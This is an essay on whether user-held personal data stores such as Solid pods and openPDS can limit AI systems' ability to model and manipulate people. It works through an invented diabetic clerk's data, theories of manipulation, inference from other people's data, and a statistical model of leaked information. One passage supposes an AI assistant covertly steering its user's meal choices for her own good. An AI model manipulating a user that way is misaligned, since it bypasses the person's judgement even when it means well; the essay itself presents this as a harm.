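# Can user-held personal data stores limit AI systems' power to model and manipulate people?

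## What a personal data store is and how AI systems learn about people

A personal data store is a place, online or on a person's own device, where that person controls their data and others need permission to use it. It might hold messages, photographs, health records, purchases and location history. On most of the internet today, each company instead keeps its own copy of the data it gathers about a customer.

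Many AI systems adjust what they show, charge or tell each person based on information about that person. If people held this information themselves in personal data stores, such systems might learn less about them and have less power to steer them. Whether this would happen depends on how the store works and how AI systems get information about people.

Personal data stores go by several names. *Personal Information Management Systems* (Janssen and Singh, 2022) uses its title as an umbrella term that also covers "data vaults" and "data spaces". In Solid, an open web standard, the store is called a "pod". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes individuals as the "holders" of their information in *Personal Information Management Systems* (2020). It lists two basic features: access control, which determines who may read what,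 and an access trail, which records who has read it. Together these give a person custody, meaning control over where their data is stored and who may read it. Custody is narrower than control over what others can learn about the person, and much of the disagreement about data stores comes from this difference.

### Three forms of store

Most stores run on a provider's servers. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Personal information management systems: a user-centric privacy utopia?*, called cloud hosting by far the most common form at the time. In Solid, a person chooses a pod provider, and apps then ask for permission to read or change particular files. The owner can move the pod to another provider. According to *Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security & Privacy Obligations* (Esposito, Horne and colleagues, 2022), the host sets internal rules, patches the software and employs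 security staff who need access to the server's logs. Logging in usually involves a separate identity provider, which vouches for the user and can trace which services they visit. People with hosted pods therefore still have to trust the host and the identity provider to some extent, even when the pod's contents stay private.

Other stores are kept on equipment that the person owns. Databox, a research design, is a physical box for the home, and the EDPS also mentions Nextcloud, free software that people can install themselves. No hosting company holds the data, but the owner has to keep the machine secure and running. Fallatah, Barhamgi and Perera (2023), in *Personal Data Stores (PDS)*, note that it is hard to reach locally stored data safely from anywhere at any time.

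*openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes a further design, in which outside code runs inside the store and only the result leaves. The paper's example is a music service that has to choose the next song. Normally the service would collect data about the listener's habits and activity on its own servers. Under openPDS, the listener first sees which data the service's code will read, with examples of the answers it will return, and then installs that code in the store. When the service requests a song, the code reads the permitted data inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that blocks it from everything else. The store then sends back a song title without the underlying data. openPDS can run on the owner's server or as a hosted service, so this design can be combined with either of the other forms.

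A service can still learn more than intended by combining many answers. If it asks once a day whether someone is at home, it learns little, but if it asks every minute, it can reconstruct the person's routine. De Montjoye and colleagues acknowledge that an app might query too often or collude with other apps, and they suggest refusing some requests or adding random error to the replies. However, noisy answers are useless for some purposes, and a refusal can itself reveal information.

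The same principle extends to questions about many people at once. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets *n* participants with private inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ jointly compute a result *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) without showing one another their inputs. A shop could use it to count how many of its customers are nearby without learning their names. One version splits each input into shares, so that any *t* + 1 shares reconstruct it and fewer reveal nothing. Ramesh, Zhao and Goel (2023), in *Decentralised, Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, build on a way of adding such computation to Solid, whose pods could not run computations themselves at the time. They note that the method hides the inputs but not what an observer can work out from *y*.

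All these designs are better at access control than at usage control, which limits what recipients do with data once they have it. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh observe that once data crosses an organisation's boundary, its owner becomes less able to see and direct its use. Contracts can partly address this. For instance, the British data store company Mydex forbids app developers to pass data on to third parties unless the notice for their app expressly permits it, but the store has no technical means of checking that developers comply.

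### Five routes to a profile

A profile is what a system records or estimates about one person, including guesses at information the person never supplied. Bridget Walsh, an invented example, is a payroll clerk at a bus company who has type 2 diabetes and has not told her employer. She has written a few public posts, and she uses an AI assistant to plan meals and draft letters. Information about her can reach an AI system by five routes.

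| Route | Bridget's data | Could a store close it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| What she tells the system | Questions to her assistant about meals and blood sugar | Largely, if the provider keeps no copy |
| What a service observes | When she opens the assistant; products she lingers over; her phone's location | In part |
| What others sell or pass on | Loyalty-card purchases; a data broker's file | In part, and only for future records |
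| What is public | Posts about a diabetes charity walk, her street and late buses | No |
| What a system infers | Probable diabetes; weeks when money is short; likely vote | No, though it can withhold some inputs |

The routes adapt a classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*. It sorts personal data by origin into provided, observed, derived and inferred, and estimates that people's awareness is high for data they provide and low for data others infer. Derived data, such as an average spend per visit, comes from simple calculation and is treated here as inference. Public and purchased data need their own routes because permission works differently when someone other than the person can hand the data over.

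When Bridget sends a message to her assistant, the company behind it receives the text immediately, unless the model runs on her own device. A personal data store can't undo that, but it could hold the assistant memory, which is what an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. Bridget could then read those notes, delete them, or decline to show them to a different assistant. Keeping the memory in her store limits what the company can learn about her from conversations only to the extent that the company relies on her copy and discards its own.

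Observation is harder to block, because a service necessarily has access to what happens on its own servers. The OECD list runs from cookies and loyalty cards, which people notice to some degree, to how long someone pauses over a spot on the screen, which they rarely think about. A store helps where the person controls the sensor, so it would do nothing about a security camera in a shop. De Montjoye and colleagues describe a check-in app that would ordinarily demand a phone's location. In their version, the user gives the app only network access, the location record goes to the store, and the app's operator receives a summary.

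A store would work for data that others sell or pass on only if the original holder gave up its own copy and asked the store for the data each time. Bridget's supermarket would have to read her purchases from her store instead of its own database, and brokers would still have the copies they already hold. Some holders may have to keep their copies. The EDPS gives the example of tax declarations, which the law requires someone to store for some years. EU data protection law also allows certain processing without consent, for example to detect fraud. Much personal data also concerns several people. Bridget's sister may have messages about the diagnosis in her own store, and she, not Bridget, decides who reads them. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh found that designers had given little thought to the wishes of people who appear in someone else's store.

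Public traces are posts, photos, records and other material about a person that anyone can read without asking permission. Bridget could publish future posts from a pod and restrict who sees them, but a post about a charity walk is meant to reach strangers. Developers also gather public pages in bulk to train models. *Mapping Relevant Data Collection Mechanisms for AI Training*, a policy paper that the OECD approved in 2025, covers this web scraping alongside data that users provide, donated data, commercial licences and open datasets.

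Inference means estimating a fact about a person from other data, whether their own or other people's. A supermarket's AI system that has examined many shoppers' purchases may connect a pattern with diabetes and apply it to Bridget, who never mentioned the disease. The system does this outside her data store, so the store can't prevent it. Data portability, the European right to take a copy of one's data to another service, doesn't give her the result either. The OECD reports that EU data protection authorities read that right as covering what a person volunteered and what a service observed, but not what a company derived or inferred. Bridget's store could therefore contain every purchase she has made and still not include the supermarket's guess about her health.

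### Modelling and influence

The power to model a person is the ability to predict their traits or behaviour, and the power to influence them is the ability to change what they think or do. Either power can exist without the other. For example, a bank that scores Bridget's card payments for fraud models her without changing her decisions, while a shop that puts chocolate beside every till influences her without knowing who she is.

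In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that knowing someone's habits, finances and health makes it easier to see what motivates them, where they are weak, when they are most open to influence and how to frame an appeal. Digital services can act on that knowledge by rearranging a screen for one user or sending a notification at a chosen moment. But a system does not need a profile to exploit weaknesses that most people share. The same paper describes how an opening price anchors later judgements of value, and how news that others have already chosen something encourages people to follow.

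A personal data store acts on influence indirectly, by reducing the data that goes into the model. It would not affect influence that works without personal data, such as placing chocolate by the till. How much protection it offers depends on how much a message gains from personalisation, which means changing what a system says or shows according to what it knows about the recipient. If a well-made general message works almost as well as a tailored one, even perfect control over personal data would remove little persuasive power.

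Few people would want to prevent every kind of influence. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can evaluate, and coercion, which removes the acceptable alternatives. Both of those happen in the open. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. A manipulator can lie to plant a false belief, but can also play on fear or desire without saying anything untrue.

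They illustrate the line with a doctor's advertisements. Contact details shown to visitors on a health website are unlikely to manipulate anyone. It is manipulative, however, for a psychiatrist to target advertisements at people suspected of depression and show them only at the hours when those people are thought to feel worst. An insurer could likewise send Bridget either of two advertisements. One sets out what a policy covers for people with diabetes. The other arrives on evenings when her glucose readings have frightened her, with no sign of why it came then. From the access trail in her store, Bridget could see that the insurer had read her health data, but not which advertisement followed. She could prevent the second by refusing access to the readings, but access control alone would not let her permit the first and forbid the second.

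On this account, manipulation can harm people even when it is well meant. If Bridget's assistant covertly steered her towards better meals, it would interfere with how she makes decisions, even if it made her healthier. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could sometimes justify that harm, and that manipulation may be a matter of degree.

Their definition excludes open appeals to guilt or temptation, which some philosophers also consider manipulative because they get around a person's reasoning even when the person can see what is happening. That view supports a somewhat wider definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement, either by hidden means or by exploiting their weaknesses. The wider definition suits questions about personal data, since a profile that reveals a weakness is useful to a manipulator whether or not the approach is concealed.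 Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object to the separate claim that manipulated people thereby lose autonomy, the capacity to make their own decisions. They argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that experiments should establish whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### Three positions

Supporters of user-held data stores argue that if people kept their own data and services had to ask for it, AI systems would know less about them and could steer them less. Critics reply that these stores protect people far less than they appear to, because a system can estimate what people withhold from public traces and other people's data. Advocates of legal limits, including Viljoen in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argue that individual control is the wrong tool for a collective problem and that public institutions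 must decide what organisations may collect and do.

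## The case for letting people hold their own data

The best-known supporter of personal data stores is Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web and later began Solid. In his September 2025 essay *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, he wrote that it was not too late to "re-empower individuals, and take the web back". He complained that smartwatch readings go to one company and credit card records to another, while the person who generated both normally can't see either. "You should own it," he wrote of this data (quoted in Currier, 2025). In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that the primacy "of the person, of the individual" should apply to AI too (New Vision, *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web*, 2026).

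John Bruce founded the company Inrupt with Berners-Lee to develop Solid. In Technology Magazine's *World Wide Web Day 2025* (2025), he says that if language models consume everyone's data, "we'll become their servants", because the models will make our decisions for us too easily. Berners-Lee does not think that data stores are enough. The title of Revell's interview with him, *You have to specifically outlaw addictive systems* (2025), comes from his call for legislation.

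Many of the people who make this case have a job or an investment that depends on it. Berners-Lee is Inrupt's chief technology officer, according to *Tim Berners-Lee*, his biography on the World Wide Web Consortium's website. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is Inrupt's Chief of Security Architecture. He has written the fullest argument for keeping personal data apart from AI systems, and he mentions his work for the company in it. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell data stores.

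### From portability to dominion

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, go further than Berners-Lee. They object that when someone uses the European right to data portability, the original company still has the data, and the person has nowhere of their own to put the copy. They want to replace this right with "dominion", under which people would hold their own data from the start, private by default, and companies would send their software to it. In one of their examples, an app that compares someone's heart rate with the films they watch would run inside that person's own data environment, so neither the maker of the heart monitor nor the film service would need the other's records.

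Part of their argument is that a central store needs fewer connections between services, and each connection is another place where data can leak. If *n* services exchange a person's data directly, they need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. Fenwick and colleagues suggest a consumer might use eighty services, which would need up to 3,160 connections to each other but only eighty to a central store. But a thief who breaks into the store gets all the data at once.

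They also argue on moral grounds that data has become part of who a person is, so control over it should be a fundamental right rather than a favour that companies grant on conditions. The MyData movement, an international network of companies, researchers and campaigners with roots in Finland, also wants individuals to direct how their data moves between organisations. Businesses it calls "operators" would manage stores and permissions on people's behalf.

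Fenwick and colleagues criticise Solid pods as Inrupt sells them. They call that model "enterprise-centric" because a broadcaster or a government typically gives pods to its own customers or citizens. In a BBC trial, for instance, selected users gathered their viewing and listening history in pods, and the BBC used it to tailor programmes to them. A person might end up with pods from several organisations, each holding another copy of their profile. Fenwick and colleagues also object that data in pods is accessible by default. Their evidence for this is thin, because the article they cite describes people revoking access to most classes of data, with exceptions where the law requires access. Of the four authors, Paulius Jurcys co-founded Prifina, which builds the private-by-default kind of store that their article recommends, and Michael Fertik is managing partner of the investment firm Heroic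 Ventures.

### One request in Solid

Suppose that Bridget keeps her glucose readings in a Solid pod and wants her dietitian, Omar, to see them until the end of March.

The first step is to identify each user. Bridget and Omar each have a WebID, a web address that names a person or organisation. Esposito and colleagues explain that anyone who looks it up gets a short profile. Omar opens an app that works with Solid and logs in through his identity provider, which gives the app a signed credential. Bridget's pod can check the signature without keeping a password for Omar.

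Next, Bridget sets a permission rule, which would amount to "Omar can read the glucose folder". *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*, a 2025 essay by Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security that first appeared on Inrupt's blog, gives "Alice can read this document" as a typical rule. The pod's server stores Bridget's rule alongside the folder and applies it whichever app Omar uses.

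Omar's app then sends a request to read a file. The server checks his WebID and the requested action against the rule. If they match, it sends the app a copy of the file. Otherwise, it rejects the request. Omar would need a separate permission to add his own notes.

At the end of March, Bridget revokes the app's access by deleting the rule. The server rejects the app's next request, but the app keeps any readings it has already saved.

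The design makes apps replaceable. In a 2022 post to a W3C mailing list, Berners-Lee pointed out that every app reaches the store through the same interface, so a developer can write a new app without building a new store. If Omar's app started showing Bridget advertisements for insulin pumps, he could switch to another app and she would lose nothing.

Solid's permission system also has gaps. In *From Resource Control to Digital Trust with User-Managed Access*, Termont, Dedecker and colleagues (2024) object that whoever requests data has to reveal their full WebID to the pod's server, even when it would be enough to prove one fact, such as being a registered dietitian. Each server also keeps its own rules, so someone with several pods can't easily manage them from one place. Esposito and colleagues add that Solid sends over the open web some messages that would once have stayed inside a single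 organisation. An eavesdropper can infer a lot from the timing and size of such messages without decrypting them.

A W3C working group is turning these ideas into a formal web standard. *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), a November working draft based heavily on Solid, lets a person attach a purpose and an end date to a permission. Bridget could therefore give Omar access for "dietary advice" until 31 March without having to remember to delete the permission. The draft's privacy section is still almost empty. The draft also allows a server to list files that a reader can't open, so a file with "diabetes" in its address could reveal Bridget's condition to someone with no right to read the file.

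### Sending the question to the data

Omar needs the readings themselves, but many services need only a conclusion drawn from them. For those services, openPDS includes SafeAnswers, which runs a service's code inside the store. De Montjoye and colleagues developed it because the usual alternative of removing names from data before sharing it works badly on detailed records. Earlier research on the movements of one and a half million people indicated that four approximate places and times could be enough to identify one person. Making such records safe would mean blurring or deleting most of what makes them useful. SafeAnswers leaves the records intact but releases very little information from them.

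Bridget's supermarket, for example, might want to recommend one of eight weekly menus to her. If her glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes, it produces 2,016 readings a week. The supermarket could ask for all of them, or it could install code in her personal data store that reads them and returns a menu number.

| | Raw data released | Answer released |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the store | 2,016 readings, each with a time | "Menu 6" |
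| What it shows about her days | Roughly when she eats, and which evenings go badly | Nothing |
| What it shows about her health | Diabetes, and how well she controls it | Possibly diabetes, if menu 6 is low in carbohydrate |
| Later uses | Any question the supermarket thinks of | Little beyond this recommendation |

The answer doesn't reveal when Bridget's readings have frightened her, so an advertiser couldn't use it to approach her on such an evening. But it may still reveal her diagnosis. A recommendation that suits her closely has to depend on her condition, so anyone who knows how the menus differ can infer the condition from the recommendation. The supermarket could avoid this by letting her data store choose the menu and show it to her without reporting back, but she would reveal the choice when she ordered the food.

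Information from repeated answers also accumulates. A choice among eight menus reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and about 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different label. Eleven such answers could in theory reveal that much. Bridget's answers would reveal far less because her menus would repeat from week to week, but a service that asked varied questions could get closer to the limit.

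De Montjoye and colleagues also point out that a store containing only one person's data can't show how unusual an answer is. If Bridget were the only customer in her town on menu 6, nothing in her store would reveal it. It is also hard to check whether a series of answers is safe in combination. An exact calculation for three or more releases is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Automatically checking that a service's code does what its developer claims was also an unsolved problem when they wrote.

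The designers tried openPDS in two field studies. One used phones to follow people with depression or post-traumatic stress, and a comparison group, for a month. The other involved 70 young parents around Trento in Italy. Participants in the first study rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average. This suggests that people will accept a store, but it doesn't measure how much less an outside service learns about them. That study also shows how sensitive a store's contents can be, since the researchers were using speech and social behaviour to reproduce psychiatric diagnoses.

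### Keeping the store apart from the AI

Who holds personal data matters more with AI assistants, because they work better the more they know about their users. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, expects a good assistant to need more intimate access to someone's life than their email provider or phone has. He proposes that the company running the AI should not also run the personal data store.

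One of his reasons is the division of labour. Building a capable model and protecting sensitive records take different skills, and a company that competes on its model's performance has less reason to excel at security. If the two are separate, each can improve independently. A separate store would also let Bridget use one model for letters and another for meals without having to tell both about her diet.

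His main concern, though, is integrity, by which he means that data is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. An assistant that relies on an old or mistaken record gives bad advice, and its user now often has no way to find the error. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite a 2019 audit in which at least 40% of the personal attributes supplied by data brokers were "not at all" accurate.

Schneier sets six requirements for the store. It should accept every kind of personal data, including what other systems have inferred about the person, and it should work with many different AI models. It should prove that its data is accurate, for instance to a bank considering a loan. It should let the person quickly grant and withdraw access to any part of it and see who has looked. It should be secure against attackers who try to read or change the data. It should be easy enough for people with no security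 training to use.

He concludes from this that "AI can't easily manipulate you because you see what data it's using", and adds that the person can correct the data. The argument is convincing when manipulation depends on a false record. If an assistant told Bridget that she had already agreed to a more expensive insurance policy, she could check her store and find no agreement. The argument is less convincing when the record is true, as it would be if the insurer timed an advertisement to her worst evenings.

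Accuracy can even help the manipulator. Anybody Bridget lets into a verified store can learn her weaknesses far more reliably than from a broker's mistaken profile. Inrupt's *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026) presents this accuracy as an advantage to its business customers, promising them "verified, authentic data across contexts" and the ability to offer "hyper-personal" products. The third requirement creates a related problem, because a bank or employer that can ask for proof from the store can make that proof a condition of a loan or a job. Bridget's right to refuse would then give her little protection.

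### The argument in five premises

Supporters rarely set out in full why personal data stores would weaken AI systems' hold over people. The strongest version of the argument has five premises:

1. Data that companies now keep in bulk moves into stores that people control, and the companies stop keeping full copies. *Empirical.*
2. A company that wants profiles of many people then has to ask each of them, and some refuse, so bulk profiles cost more and cover fewer people. *The need to ask follows from the design; the number who refuse is empirical.*
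3. With fewer and thinner profiles, AI systems predict people's traits and behaviour less accurately. *Empirical.*
4. Systems that predict people less accurately are worse at choosing whom to target and what to show them, and so have less influence over them. *Empirical.*
5. Much of the influence lost in this way is manipulative, and people are better off without it. *Partly empirical, partly a value judgement.*

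The conclusion depends on every premise. The third could fail if AI systems can infer personal information from other sources, and the fourth could fail if they can persuade people without a profile.

The second premise depends heavily on how people respond to requests for their data, though it looks the safest. If a request costs a company *r* and a proportion *p* of people agree, each profile costs *r*/*p*. At a penny per request, a profile costs four pence if a quarter of people agree and just over a penny if nine in ten do. Neither price would deter a large advertiser. Stores would therefore limit profiling mainly by letting people refuse and drop out of the data. If most people click "agree" without reading, as they might to get a discount, few will drop out.

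Solid could make people who do agree easier to profile. Today, a company that wants to know about Bridget's purchases, movements and health has to deal with several brokers, and some of the data isn't for sale. A standard interface would let it request everything from one place. Some supporters also want people to record more than they do now. *Give more data, awareness and control to individual citizens*, a proposal from the Covid-19 pandemic, rejects limiting data at its source. It recommends that people collect detailed records of their own movements and decide what to share. Such a store is safer than a central database only if its owner makes good decisions about access.

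Research on personal data stores has mostly not tested whether they limit AI systems' power to model and manipulate people. *A Systematic Review on Privacy-Aware IoT Personal Data Stores* (2024) examined five studies that used stores to address privacy problems. Three-fifths of the findings concerned giving users more control, and the rest complying with privacy law. A store can do both without making an outside system's predictions about its owner any less accurate.

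### Controlling data after its release

A practical objection to the first premise is that a company can copy what it reads in a pod, and revoking its permission later doesn't delete the copy. If enough people granted access even briefly, the company could rebuild the central database that personal data stores were supposed to replace. Some of the data would go out of date, but records of lasting conditions, such as Bridget's diabetes, would stay accurate.

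The usual reply is usage control, which Solid does not have. *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (Basile, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2023) describes Solid's protection as basic access control and proposes adding usage control. The design requires recipients to open the data inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that protects its contents from the machine's other software. It also uses a blockchain, a record that many computers share and no single party can secretly alter.

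In Bridget's case, Omar's app would send its request from inside the sealed environment. Her pod would return the readings with her conditions, and the app's copy would never leave the sealed storage. The environment would delete it on 31 March. If Bridget moved the date to 28 February, a program on the blockchain would send the new date to every device with a copy. Her pod could also request evidence from those devices at any time that they were meeting the conditions.

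This answers the objection about copies, at least for time limits, because a computer can check a date. Purposes are much harder to check. In Basile and colleagues' scenario, a researcher keeps her access to medical data because her app belongs to the field of medical research. That label describes only the app's general purpose, so it can't show what someone does with a particular result. Omar's app could qualify as dietary advice and still show him a summary that he passed on to an insurer. And if a company trained a model on Bridget's readings inside the sealed environment and was then allowed to take the model out, deleting the readings would not remove what the model had learned from them.

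The blockchain creates its own privacy problem, because most blockchains are public and anyone could read where Bridget's data is kept and what conditions she has set. A rule that limits a file to diabetes care reveals nearly as much as the file does. Basile and colleagues suggest encrypting these entries.

Other work on Solid has focused on expressing conditions clearly. Termont and colleagues built two prototypes that move permission decisions to a separate server, which could manage several pods and handle richer rules about purpose. Neither their system nor the standard behind it specifies how to withdraw a condition on use after the data has been shared. W3C's draft records the purpose of a permission but leaves its enforcement to others.

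SafeAnswers and usage control work well together, since a store that releases only a menu number leaves much less data to police. But both need the recipient's cooperation. A hospital that already answers to regulators might accept sealed hardware and regular checks. An advertiser that profits from reusing data has little reason to accept them unless the law requires it or so many people insist on it that the advertiser can't do business without those people.

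## The case that holding your own data does not stop inference

Critics of personal data stores argue that even if every company that read Bridget's store obeyed her conditions and deleted its copies on time, AI systems could still infer much of what she withheld. Their earliest objections are about how much control a store gives its owner. The more serious ones are about other people's data, which can suggest that Bridget has diabetes even if no record leaves her store.

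### Control over hosting

In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of attempts to take personal data out of companies' databases, few of which had found many users. They thought supporters had confused where data is stored, a technical feature, with privacy, a social value. To separate the two, they asked what someone would need to have complete control over their data while still using social networks and online shops.

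Renting a private server from Amazon would give a person more control than a Facebook account does, but Amazon hands over customers' data when a court orders it to. To avoid this, the data would have to be kept on an always-on machine in the person's home. The software would have to be open source and checked by outsiders, and checking every update would make silent automatic updates very difficult. Someone would also have to vouch for the hardware, which might contain a backdoor. The owner would need the time and skill to make backups and manage security. Even then, anyone who received the data could pass it on. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that absolute control is impossible in practice, and that control over information is probably the wrong way to think about privacy.

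The last point draws on the work of Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's five authors, who holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. On this view, Bridget's readings may properly go to her dietitian but not to her insurer, wherever they are stored. The impossibility of absolute control is a weaker objection, because a store is worthwhile if it gives Bridget enough control to deny companies a good part of the data they now use.

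The paper also warns that more control "almost inevitably translates to more decisions", and that people cope badly with too many. If each of the eighty services in Fenwick and colleagues' example asked for five kinds of data, Bridget would have 400 permissions to decide on and might well start agreeing to everything.

### Replies from people who build such systems

Seda Gürses, who wanted a debate between the critics and the builders, collected the responses in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Appendix to ‘Unlikely Outcomes’*. Günes Acar, a researcher at KU Leuven, doubted that a system needs a thousand privacy settings to give people more control. Sonja Buchegger, who studied peer-to-peer social networks, added that good default settings reduce the number of decisions people have to make. She wrote beside many of the concerns on the paper's list that they were "not specific to decentralized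 systems". For example, people can't check a central provider's promises either, and hardware can have a backdoor no matter who owns it.

Buchegger also saw an advantage in spreading data out. If someone sets up their own system badly, they probably endanger only their own data, whereas one security hole in a central service can expose millions of people. This applies best to machines at home, because customers of a hosted store share their provider's software and may share its flaws.

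George Danezis, then at Microsoft, agreed that these systems had failed but gave other reasons. He thought it wrong to treat personal data as a commodity to license or sell, because privacy concerns identity, intimacy and feeling exposed. He also found decentralised software miserable to build. He estimated that an app showing his friends which pub he was in would take him about two days to write using rented central servers. If the data sat on users' own devices, he would have to keep their phones and laptops synchronised, find a way for the devices to connect and rewrite much of the code in several programming languages.

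The critics replied to respondents in *Unlikely Outcomes?*, by Barocas, Gürses and colleagues. Solon Barocas said that respondents who found the same faults in centralised services "were actually arguing our point" that neither design fixes them. Arvind Narayanan conceded that the original paper had not separated the problems peculiar to decentralised systems from those that centralised systems share. The shared problems do not justify leaving data with companies, but they are a reason not to expect too much from moving it.

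Both men had worked on Adnostic, a design that keeps data with its owner. It builds an advertising profile inside a person's web browser, so advertisers don't need outside trackers to follow that person online. This reduces what companies learn, but the person still sees advertisements chosen to fit the profile. Keeping data with its owner can therefore limit modelling by outsiders while leaving much of the targeting in place.

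### Consent, one store at a time

European law offers several grounds for processing personal data. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh find that designers have built data stores around two of them, the person's consent and a contract with that person, both of which depend on the individual agreeing. A store can present a request for data more clearly and enforce the answer, but the individual still has to judge what a company might do with the data. Someone could let an app build a detailed profile without realising that the developer might later use it to manipulate them or others.

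More information may not fix this. Stores typically require developers to state what data an app will use and why, but Janssen, Cobbe and Singh found little discussion of making developers explain why less sensitive data wouldn't be enough. One promising remedy they mention is for civil society groups to write default settings that people can adopt. That would address the complaint about too many decisions, but a person's defaults, however good, would govern only their own store.

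Most data store companies also want apps to run across many people's stores at once, which Janssen, Cobbe and Singh call collective computation. A supermarket could install its code in 100,000 data stores and combine the small result from each. It would learn how purchases relate to illness across a population, without the cost and legal risk of keeping the records itself. Bridget could never see that pattern by examining only her own data. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh conclude that "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power".

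This limits what SafeAnswers can achieve. Releasing an answer instead of raw readings protects the person who gives it, but a company can still learn a rule from many people's answers and apply it to someone who gave none.

### Learning from the people who agree

Target, an American retailer, similarly inferred pregnancy from shopping records. A few of its customers had revealed that they were pregnant by joining its baby shower registry. Target's analysts worked out how these women's purchases differed from those of other customers, then searched for the same pattern in other customers' records. This let them identify women who were probably pregnant but hadn't told Target, even if those women knew no one on the registry.

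A few people's willingness to disclose something determines what companies can infer about everyone who shares their more visible traits. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. One more refusal makes less difference as the people who consent become a more representative sample.

Some invented figures show how few people need to share their data for inference to work. Suppose Bridget's supermarket has a million customers with loyalty cards, and 1% of them let it read their health records. If 7% of those 10,000 people have diabetes, the supermarket has 700 diabetic customers to study. If half of them shop in a certain way, the true figure for all its diabetic customers is probably within four percentage points of 50%. Records from the other 99% would narrow the margin to about 0.4 points, which would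 hardly change how the supermarket treated anyone.

Bridget is among the 99% who refused, but her loyalty card shows the same pattern. If 5% of customers without diabetes also shop that way, the pattern fits 35,000 customers with diabetes and 46,500 without, so the supermarket's estimate of the chance that she has diabetes rises from 7% to 43%.

That estimate would be wrong for more than half of the people who fit the pattern. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a statistic about a group to a bet about one person. He says a company violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction needn't be correct. A customer the supermarket wrongly marks as diabetic can also be harmed, and might have to reveal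 her real medical history to correct the mistake.

Mühlhoff distinguishes this threat from two older ones, the theft of data that its holder meant to keep secret and the re-identification of people in a dataset without names. Prediction requires neither, because the supermarket needs only pairs of shopping lists and diagnoses to train its model and can delete every name first. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely does not apply to anonymous data. Mühlhoff argues that people who consent to share their data are also deciding for others. He wants the law to protect the community from the predictive power of large data processors, as well as protecting each person's own records.

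*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that consent can't prevent this harm, because the people whose data made the inference possible validly agreed to share it. It recommends acting on the inference instead, by forbidding certain uses, removing the data that gives the trait away or applying differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random error to results so that including or omitting any one person's record barely changes them. It is a doubtful remedy for this problem, because if the supermarket's rule hardly changes when one of the 700 leaves, it still works on Bridget. Mühlhoff seems right to list differential privacy as a protection against re-identification, not prediction.

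Other people's data can sometimes benefit people who share none of their own. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) mentions Google's use of searches to estimate the spread of flu, which could help people who never searched for anything. It adds that many such benefits would need only aggregated data.

### One friend, then ten

The supermarket still needed to know what Bridget bought. In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues model a case in which someone shares no data, but a company can still learn about them from the data of people who resemble them.

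In a simple model, each person has a trait, such as how far left or right their politics are, measured on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. Any two friends' traits have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that they match exactly. Each person's data equals their trait plus random noise, which also has variance 1 and is independent from person to person. All the quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

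With no data, the company can only guess the average, and its expected squared error is 1. Acemoglu and colleagues call the fall in this error "leaked information". A fall of 0.32 means the data explains 32% of the variance in the trait.

**Your friend shares and you don't.** Your friend's data has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with your trait is *r*. The share explained is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the data:

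*r*² / 2

At *r* = 0.8, this is 0.64 / 2 = 0.32, or 32%.

**You both share.** Your friend's data leaves a variance of *u* = 1 − *r*²/2 unexplained. Your own data measures what remains, again with noise of variance 1, so it explains a further *u*² / (*u* + 1). Adding the two parts gives:

(1 − *u*) + *u*² / (*u* + 1) = 1 / (1 + *u*) = 2 / (4 − *r*²)

At *r* = 0.8, this is 2 / 3.36, or 59.5%. Your data alone would have explained 50%.

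**Several friends share.** Because all the friends are alike in the model, the company can simply average their data. For *n* friends, the average still has covariance *r* with your trait, and its variance is (2 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The share explained without your data is therefore:

*n r*² / (2 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten friends and *r* = 0.8, this is 6.4 / 9.2, or about 70%, which leaves *u* = 0.304 unexplained. If you share as well, the total rises to 1 / 1.304, or about 77%.

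| Correlation between friends | One friend shares, you don't | One friend and you share | Ten friends share, you don't | Ten friends and you share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32.0% | 59.5% | 69.6% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 53.3% | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 50.5% | 10.5% | 52.8% |

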